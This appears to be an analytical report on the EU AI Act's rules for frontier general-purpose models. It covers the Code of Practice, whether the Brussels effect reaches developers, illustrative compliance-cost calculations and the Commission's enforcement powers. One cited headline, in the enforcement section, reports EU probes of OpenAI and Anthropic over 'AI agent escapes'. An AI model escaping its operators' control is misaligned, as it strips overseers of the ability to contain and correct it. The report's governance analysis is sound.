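# How Global AI Governance and US-China Competition Determine the Relevance of EU AI Safety Rules

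## What the EU's AI safety rules require and what it means for them to be relevant

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. That chapter contains the EU's safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

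Few of the companies that build frontier models are European. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places most frontier development in the United States and China. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are the borderline cases. Both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing power put them below the frontier. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), which the Brussels research centre CERRE produced with support from Amazon and Microsoft, says frontier models appear to be concentrated in a few mostly American firms, while the rest of the industry's technology is spread across more companies. The EU therefore cannot supervise the development of most frontier models. It gains leverage when a developer wants to offer a model in Europe.

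### Duties for every general-purpose model

Chapter V places its duties on the developer, which the Act calls the provider once it puts a model on the EU market. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, summarises the law as covering anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are established. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, as listed in the law firm Hogan Lovells' one-page *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

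The rules also cover a developer that sells only a chatbot and keeps the underlying model to itself. Building a model into one's own product and selling that product counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Models that a company uses purely internally and without affecting anyone's rights are exempt, unless they are among the most capable models. Companies that adapt somebody else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

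Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose AI model four duties. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and provide this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models. It must give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand its abilities and limits. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the notices by which rights holders keep their works out of automated data collection. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content used in training, the only item meant for the general public, on a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current wording, including the amendments of July 2026.

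These duties do not require anyone to make a model safe. The European Commission justifies them by the needs of companies further down the supply chain. For example, a company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model cannot meet its own legal obligations unless it knows what that model does. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from both documentation duties if they publish the model's trained parameters and architecture under a free licence, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

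### The extra duties for systemic risk

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the legal definition, which ties the risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and to a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

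Article 55 requires more than documentation from developers of these models. They must evaluate each model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" from the model's development, release or use, and they must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* gives the text of these duties, and Hogan Lovells lists a further one, adequate cybersecurity to prevent outsiders from stealing or tampering with the model.

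The words "at Union level" matter for any claim that the Act has worldwide influence, because they mean a developer must account to the EU for possible harm in Europe but not in Brazil or India. Yet a model that helps someone make a pathogen is hardly less dangerous when used abroad. The Act also does not require a licence for frontier models. A developer decides when a model is ready, and the AI Office has to judge afterwards whether the evaluation and safeguards were good enough.

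To sort out which models carry these duties, Article 51 uses training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations that went into training. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

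6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the threshold. For a model with a quarter of the parameters trained on the same text, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. Schwab and colleagues note that California's law on frontier models applies from 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, so the model in the example would have safety duties in the EU but not under the Californian law. They also use the Californian figure to decide which companies are at the frontier, so Mistral's position below it does not exempt the company from the EU's systemic-risk duties.

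### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks but does not specify how, or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides a procedure. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

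A developer that follows the safety and security chapter first writes a framework, a standing document on how it will find and handle risks over a model's life. For each model, it must then examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. The framework must state in advance which levels of risk the developer will accept. If testing shows that the model exceeds those levels, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The developer sends its reasoning and results to the AI Office in a model report, normally before release, and outside evaluators must take part in the assessment unless one of the Code's exceptions applies. The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay".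 A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide an untrained person through part of the work of making a pathogen. Under Article 55 alone, the developer and the AI Office could argue at length over whether a warning and a filter reduce the risk enough. The Code requires the developer to compare the test result with a limit it set in advance and to defend the comparison. But the developer chooses the limit, so a company with a high tolerance for risk can set a permissive one and comply with it. The AI Office would then have to challenge the limit, which takes technical staff as well as legal powers.

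The Code has modest legal force. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, such codes have "limited legal effect" and provide no presumption of conformity. Developers would gain that presumption by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard, and Article 53 of the AI Act treats the Code as a temporary substitute until one is available. Most large American developers signed the Code, though Meta did not. Developers that don't sign must still meet every duty the Act places on them and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

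### The timetable, and what the Omnibus postponed

The amending law of July 2026, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. These are products for sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit and border control, and AI in regulated goods such as medical devices and lifts. The law does not postpone the rules for frontier models. Many accounts describe it simply as a postponement, a description that Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a guide for businesses, calls incomplete.

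| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
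| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reasons for the delay, given in Recital 40 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. Chapter V was less exposed to both problems, since one office in Brussels supervises the models and the Code stands in for the missing standards. The law's operative text leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged and amends only Article 56(6) in Chapter V, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal legal act and must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

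A single product can involve some duties that already apply and others that start later. If a firm in Madrid sells a program that uses an OpenAI model to rank job applicants, the firm's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027. OpenAI's duties for newly released models have applied since August 2025.

The distinction also affects how strongly the delays support an argument about the EU's influence. Anton Leicht, an analyst whose critique Schwab and colleagues summarise, cites repeated delays in implementation as one sign that the Act has faltered. Those delays concern the rules for recruitment software and medical devices, not the duties on models. Leicht's other claim, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, does not depend on the delays. The Commission had no power to enforce the model duties, by fines or otherwise, during their first year, so any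 record of formal enforcement starts only in August 2026.

### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Omnibus did not change this. Recital 24, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion of military uses on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors doing defence work as well as armies.

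The later part of the recital, reprinted by the data-protection firm DATUREX, extends the exclusion to products that began as civilian ones. For example, the Act does not cover an intelligence service's use of a commercial chatbot to sift intercepted messages. As the exclusion is worded, the developer of the underlying model must still carry out the evaluations and incident reporting required by Chapter V if it also offers the model to European businesses. The Act does not apply at all to a system that a company builds solely for a defence ministry.

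This greatly limits the Act's reach in the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. CERRE describes American federal policy since 2025 as an assertion of state influence over the whole AI industry, mainly in the name of winning a race with China, and Chinese AI firms as effectively subordinate to state objectives. As both governments come to treat frontier AI as a security asset, more of its use falls outside the Act. Neither would have accepted European rules for its armed forces anyway, so the EU gives up little direct control. It loses more in negotiation, because the Act gives European diplomats no working rules to offer as a model for the military uses that most worry the two powers about each other.

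### Three kinds of relevance

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described 2 August 2026 as the day that made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator". The written law partly supports that description. Schwab and colleagues compared twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that none of the others had a binding duty for model developers to evaluate their models. But even the strictest law of its kind can change very little, so "relevance" needs a more exact definition before anyone can test it.

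In the narrowest sense, the EU's AI safety rules are relevant if they bind developers inside the EU. A company that offers a frontier model there carries out the evaluations, files the reports and corrects the problems the AI Office finds. The rules are not relevant in this sense if the company ignores them without consequence. They also fall short if the company keeps its best model out of the EU, because it then breaks no rule and the rules protect nobody from that model.

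A more ambitious claim is that the rules change what developers do worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any treaty. The effect is de facto when companies follow those rules everywhere because a single worldwide practice suits them. This is hard to prove for AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own safety frameworks by the end of 2023, well before the Code existed, so the fact that a company's practice resembles the Code does not show that the EU caused it. Better evidence would be a test, a safeguard or a delayed release outside Europe that the company would not have chosen without the European rule.

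The rules can also influence other governments' laws (the de jure effect) or international agreements, even if they do not work well in the EU. For example, a foreign parliament could copy the high-risk rules before they apply in the EU.

The duty to give documentation to business customers can bind a developer in Europe without changing what it does elsewhere or influencing foreign law. A developer can give a software company in Germany the full documents that Article 53 requires and send a customer in Texas only a short product sheet, even though the model is identical. Schwab and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on AI compliance, argue that keeping two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model. If no other government adopts the duty, it changes nothing for the customer in Texas.

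## When developers follow EU rules outside Europe

A company that has to change a product for European customers can sell the changed version everywhere or keep a different one for other markets. Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect, which she published as an article in 2012 and as a book in 2020, explains when a company will choose the single version. The standard example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law of 2016. Many multinationals extended their European privacy practices elsewhere, and Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, attributes this largely to the size and appeal of the EU's single market.

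Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that Bradford treats companies' compliance with EU law as moral approval of it. They say Meta and Google changed their products because non-compliance was expensive. A company that follows a European rule worldwide because that is the cheapest option will stop when another option becomes cheaper.

### Bradford's five conditions

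Bradford expects the effect when a jurisdiction has a large market, the capacity to regulate it and stricter rules than others. The people or companies the rules target must also be unable to move out of reach easily. It must also be hard for companies to split their products or practices between markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was the first full application of the theory to AI. They judged that companies and foreign governments would probably follow parts of the EU's planned rules, and that this was especially likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because it analysed a draft of the AI Act and appeared three months before ChatGPT. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models late, after critics complained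 that the draft did not cater for models like GPT, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026). The theory therefore needs to be tested separately for frontier models.

Market size matters because it determines what a developer would lose without Europe, but public figures give only a rough idea of that loss. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance*, puts the EU market at 450 million consumers. Mei and Broyde say that Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue from Europe, but Meta's revenue comes overwhelmingly from advertising, which it could keep selling there even if it withheld an AI model. OpenAI depends much more directly on its models. It reported an average of about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, but many people use ChatGPT without paying, so this figure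 does not show the EU's share of OpenAI's revenue. Mok thinks the Brussels effect is weaker in AI than it was for social media, partly because governments now want their own models and treat AI as industrial policy.

Regulatory capacity means having both staff who understand the technology and powers that companies take seriously. The Commission has had such powers over model developers only since August 2026. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, it can request documents, evaluate models, and restrict or recall them. A developer deciding in 2025 whether to change its model worldwide could only guess how the Commission would use these powers.

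A developer that wants to follow one practice worldwide will build it around the strictest rule it faces. Chapter V is among the stricter of the laws that Schwab and colleagues compared. However, Slaughter and May sees proposals for independent testing before release as a rival. Such testing could constrain developers more than the Act, which generally leaves testing to them. If the United States made it compulsory, a developer could design its safety work to meet US requirements and reuse the results for the EU.

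*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) uses Bradford's term "inelasticity" for regulatory targets that cannot easily move. Investors can shift money abroad to escape a financial rule, but consumers mostly stay where they are. Chapter V applies regardless of where a developer trained its model, so a developer that sells in Paris cannot avoid it by training in Texas. The developer can still refuse to sell in the EU, but European companies would then lose a tool that their foreign competitors have, which would put pressure on Brussels as well as on the developer.

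Crum doubts that Bradford's theory fits the AI Act. He contrasts it with an "experimentalist" view, in which the Act is one of several approaches and interacts with the others in a more cooperative and open-ended way. That view may better describe how governments learn from one another, but it does not predict whether a company will use one safeguard worldwide or a separate one for the EU, which depends mostly on divisibility.

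### Which duties can stay in Europe

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center, argued in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (April 2026) that companies can split AI compliance by market, which they could not do with data protection. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, firms had to rebuild their data pipelines, consent systems and storage to satisfy the GDPR, and running a weaker system elsewhere then made no economic sense. An AI developer can keep the same trained model and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even for these models, he thinks the EU can shape practice only if it specifies its requirements early enough.

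*Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (Iradukunda, October 2025) is more hopeful. It argues that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the developers that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the whole model rather than the product built around it, and making a different model for each market is expensive. Schwab and colleagues also summarise this argument.

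Christoph accepts the exception for frontier models, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on the duty in question.

| Duty | What the developer has to do | Can it confine this to Europe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents for the AI Office and business customers | Write and update files | Yes, at little cost |
| Respect for copyright notices | Leave material out of the training data | Hardly, if one training run serves every market |
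| Evaluation for systemic risk | Test the model | It can confine the report, but it knows the result everywhere |
| Safeguards trained into the model | Change how the model responds | Only by maintaining a second version |
| Filters around the model | Block certain requests or answers | Often, by switching them on by region |
| Security against theft | Protect the model's parameters | No, if every market uses the same parameters |
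| Incident reports | Notify the AI Office | Yes, though tracking may cover every market |

Christoph's account fits the documents and the incident reports, while Iradukunda's fits security and safeguards trained into the model. If a thief copies a model's parameters from a server in Virginia, the copy works equally well in Berlin, so a developer cannot protect only the European model. Filters are also safeguards, but they fit Iradukunda's account less well. A developer could add a separate program that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses and run it only on European traffic. The Code's most drastic remedy is keeping a model off the market, and a developer can do that in Europe while releasing the model elsewhere on the same day.

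Evaluation lies between the two accounts. If a developer tests a model for the AI Office and finds that it helps people make a weapon, that finding applies to the model in every country. EU law does not require the developer to add a safeguard in Brazil, but its staff now know about the danger, so a later accident would be harder to excuse.

In his February article, Christoph also describes how documentation written for the EU could spread to other countries. He imagines a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can also use. He wants each evaluation summary to state the model version, the access evaluators had, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the European evaluation was good enough without ordering another.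 If every regulator has its own template, the team may have to prepare five packages. With a common format, preparing separate packages would be more expensive than reusing one, at least in countries that require such documentation.

### A worked example

The choice becomes clearer with numbers. All the numbers here are illustrative and describe no actual company.

Suppose a developer has annual sales of €20 billion, including €3 billion (15%) from the EU. After paying to run the model, it keeps half of its sales as margin, which is €1.5 billion a year in the EU and €8.5 billion elsewhere. To follow the Code, it adds a safeguard against biological misuse, which occasionally blocks legitimate questions from scientists and annoys some customers.

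Testing, reporting and lost European sales cost €60 million a year. If the developer also uses the safeguard outside Europe, it loses 1% of its margin there, or €85 million. A separate European version costs €200 million if it has to be ready on launch day. If the developer launches in Europe six months late, it can build the safeguard as a regional filter for €20 million, but it loses some European customers to rivals during the delay. That loss costs it a fifth of its half-year European margin, or €150 million.

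| Choice | Calculation, in € million | Cost in the first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply worldwide | 60 + 85 | €145 million |
| Comply only in the EU, from launch | 60 + 200 | €260 million |
| Delay the EU launch, then comply only there | 60 + 150 + 20 | €230 million |
| Leave the EU | 1,500 in lost margin | €1,500 million |

Here the developer complies worldwide. The €60 million is the same whether it complies worldwide, complies only in the EU or delays, so it has no effect on the choice between them. Write *G* for the margin lost by using the safeguard outside Europe, *V* for the cost of a separate version at launch, *D* for the margin lost through delay and *v* for the cheaper version that the delay makes possible. As long as the developer stays in the EU, worldwide compliance is cheapest when:

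*G* < *V* and *G* < *D* + *v*

With these numbers, 85 is less than both 200 and 170. If the safeguard drove away enough customers to cost more than 2% of the margin outside Europe, *G* would exceed €170 million and a delayed European launch would be cheaper. Delay would also be cheaper if European customers were patient enough that the six months cost less than €65 million. If engineers could build a separate version by launch day for less than €85 million, the developer would comply only in Europe from the start. With the other costs unchanged, the developer would leave Europe only if its European margin fell below €145 million, which corresponds to European sales of €290 million, or about 1.5% of its present turnover.

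So a large market mostly keeps a developer from leaving, and it makes delay more expensive. But it does little to make the developer use European safeguards in Texas, which depends on how *G* compares with the cost of separation. Developers keep documents in Europe because separating them costs almost nothing and publishing them worldwide might help competitors. For a safeguard trained into the model, separation can mean testing and running two models. Slaughter and May says that serving different models by region often takes a prohibitive amount of computing power.

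The example leaves out the option of breaking the rules and risking a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer would consider that option if it thought the Commission was unlikely to act.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, particularly on copyright. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

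Like Meta, the law firm Slaughter and May finds that the EU's AI codes appear to go further than the Act in many areas. It adds that signing guarantees nothing, since under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. As of September 2026, the firm still saw developers under pressure to sign, both from the AI Office and because their competitors had signed.

xAI accepted the chapter with the costliest safety work and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Perhaps the safety chapter required little that xAI did not already plan to do. Either way, a signature covers what a developer owes under European law. It contains no promise to use the same safeguards in other markets, and Iradukunda's prediction that signatories will do so rests on the cost of customising models.

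### Launches delayed or withheld

The best-known delays came from other European laws. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data-protection authority raised privacy questions. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. It brought them to European iPhones in spring 2025.

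Meta went further, saying in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU and blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. That September, its licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models granted no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. At the time, Meta was in a dispute with European privacy regulators over training on Facebook and Instagram posts.

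The AI Act's duties for models did not apply until August 2025, so none of these cases shows a developer avoiding a duty already in force. They do show how companies react when European law makes a launch uncertain. Meta found it easier to withhold the model from Europe than to change it for everyone, and customers elsewhere got the same model they would have got anyway. *D* in the worked example was probably small, because Meta gave Llama away and lost few direct sales.

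Slaughter and May thinks the AI Act could cause similar delays, partly because of a rule outside Chapter V. This rule extends the Act to AI systems run from outside the EU if people use their output inside it. A provider that cannot control where its output is used may hold back a feature, or a whole product, from European customers.

### A watermark that Anthropic applied worldwide

The clearest example of a developer applying an EU AI rule worldwide concerns labelling, not dangerous capabilities. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems to mark generated content in a form that software can read. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) states that the company and several other major providers are adding text watermarks to comply with the Act.

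A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from several candidates. A statistical watermark shifts those choices slightly, in a pattern readers cannot see. Software that knows the pattern can detect it in a longer passage, but a few words contain almost no evidence of it. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises this watermarking for every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, and it is adding watermarks to the output of older models too.

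Anthropic applies the marking worldwide, across its apps, its coding tool, its enterprise products and the interface that outside programmers use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that customers cannot turn it off. So a novelist in Chicago who uses a new Claude model receives watermarked text because of an EU law.

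Text that Claude generates in Singapore can end up on a European website, and Slaughter and May warns that content shared in this way could bring the original provider within the Act. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, therefore oversimplifies when it argues that the worldwide marking goes beyond what the law requires because nothing in the Act covers a request that starts in Singapore or São Paulo. The Commission's guidelines say that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not alone trigger the duty, but they leave unclear how a provider would prove that the use was of this kind, a problem it avoids by marking everything.

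Using the same model everywhere may also save money. Slaughter and May suggests that Anthropic's decision may have more to do with limited computing power, since running separate models by region is so expensive. This fits Bradford's theory, in which the law gives a company a reason to change and the cost of running separate versions leads it to make the change worldwide. But users also complained online that a watermark should not influence a model's choice of words at all.

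The Act explains less of what Google does. Google's SynthID watermark works on text, photos, audio and video, as United Nations University notes, and providers were already watermarking images and video before the Act. Barnes & Thornburg counts roughly 190 companies that have committed to the same EU transparency framework, but a company that commits to marking content in Europe may not mark it elsewhere.

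### Traces in company documents

Larger samples of companies give weaker evidence. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies in 2026. Nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But an American bank with a branch in Frankfurt has to mention the Act to its investors even if the bank changes none of its practices in New York. The analysis also covers companies that use AI, most of which have never trained a frontier model.

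*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how 11 providers in five countries changed their privacy policies. Using 74 policy versions and 115 supplemental documents, it identifies 3,463 changes between consecutive versions and compares them with a timeline of events. It finds that product releases and regulatory actions were the main drivers of change, though policies often changed some time after the regulatory action. The study is poor evidence for an effect of the AI Act in particular, because its data end in August 2025, the month the Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models began, and because privacy policies mostly respond to privacy law.

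Some of the study's details are still relevant to the Brussels effect. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which is a clear example of divisibility. Providers also sometimes replaced the names of specific regulations with broader phrases, and they copied and adapted one another's clauses. A European rule could therefore influence a company that never names it, through a competitor's text, and a search for the words "AI Act" would not detect that influence.

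### The problem of attribution

Anthropic named the law behind its watermark, but the reason for a developer's safety framework is rarely so clear. A developer may publish a framework worldwide because of the Code, because of California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish one since January 2026, or because of promises it made before either existed. According to the Berlin think tank interface, the Code's safety framework mirrors earlier work on frontier AI safety, so the industry may have influenced the Code rather than the reverse.

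Two early forecasts could not settle this, because both were written before the duties applied. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably make frontier companies' practices safer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested more cautiously that the Code's safety chapter might indicate the norms that shape expectations worldwide.

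A better test is a requirement in the Code that developers had not already agreed on among themselves. Harmful manipulation is the best candidate among the four dangers the Code covers, and OpenAI and Google treated it differently. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In April 2025, three months before the Commission published the Code, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework and left it to other policies, such as its terms of use. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, less than two months after Google signed the Code.

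The timing of Google's change is consistent with European influence, and California is an unlikely cause because SB 53 does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. But Google DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research on how AI manipulates people, so it might have added the category anyway. OpenAI signed the same Code and has the same duty to examine manipulation, but it can fulfil that duty in a report to the AI Office without restoring persuasion to the framework it publishes for the rest of the world.

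## Whether Brussels can enforce its rules against American developers

OpenAI's duty to examine manipulation matters only if the AI Office can find out whether the company did so and act if it did not. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had used only the mildest of them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* also reports no penalty so far.

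### From a request to a fine

A case usually begins with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This may make a formal request unnecessary, but it also helps a company that wants to gain time. A bigger weakness is that the developer writes the answer, so the AI Office has little chance of noticing if the answer omits a failed test that nobody outside the company knows about.

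The AI Office can then test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Article 92, reprinted by ai-act-law.eu, allows this if the developer's information is insufficient or if the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. A warning from the 60 outside experts on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* can also prompt a test. A simple majority of the panel must support the warning, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

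The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and source code. The developer may also have to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because it could use them to learn which tests to prepare for next time.

Disputes over who does the testing can delay access. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to take into account any contracts they had with model developers in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them. Security is another likely source of dispute. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, responded to the draft rules by asking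 for better protection of models and of companies' rights of defence. The final version still allows access to parameters. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it but cannot seize the model from a data centre in Virginia.

The Commission can next demand changes, but it can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A developer that delays access for the evaluation by six months therefore delays that demand by six months too. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. A settlement may produce safeguards sooner than a fine would, but it leaves other developers without a ruling on what the law requires.

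Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement. This power directly threatens a developer's European sales, but European companies that rely on the model would lose it too. The power is also of little use against a model that a developer runs only in its own laboratory.

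For a developer with worldwide annual turnover *T*, the highest possible fine is:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's rules, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or denies access to a model. Before deciding, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers can inspect the evidence.

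The developer can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings pause the time limit, so a developer can't escape a fine by litigating until time runs out, but it can delay a final decision for years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion under competition law in 2009, a lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024.

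Take the illustrative developer from the previous section, with sales of €20 billion. Its maximum fine is €600 million, and its cheapest way of complying costs €145 million in the first year. If it cares only about money and compares that year's cost with the fine, it complies when it thinks the chance of a maximum fine is above:

145 / 600 ≈ 24%

A fine of 1% of turnover, or €200 million, would on its own deter the developer only if it thought the AI Office had more than a 72.5% chance of catching it. A year's exclusion from the EU would cost the developer €1.5 billion in lost margin, so a 10% chance of exclusion would be enough to deter it.

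### Who would do the checking

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the European Parliament a similar figure, counting over 40 people in the AI safety unit out of more than 140 in the AI Office (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. They would have to follow every frontier developer and its incidents while also evaluating models.

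The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee who reports a hidden test failure could help a case more than several extra officials reading the company's documents.

The AI Office also started with little practical experience of the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. When cooperation is voluntary, developers can choose which governments get access and when. The August powers were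 meant to end the EU's dependence on that cooperation.

Many national governments are also behind schedule. In November 2026, 72news.ru, a Russian regional news site, relayed a Politico report that sixteen member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. Six of them, including Austria and Belgium, had chosen none, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. The delay hardly affects the duties on models, but it matters for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, because national authorities will supervise most of them.

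### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

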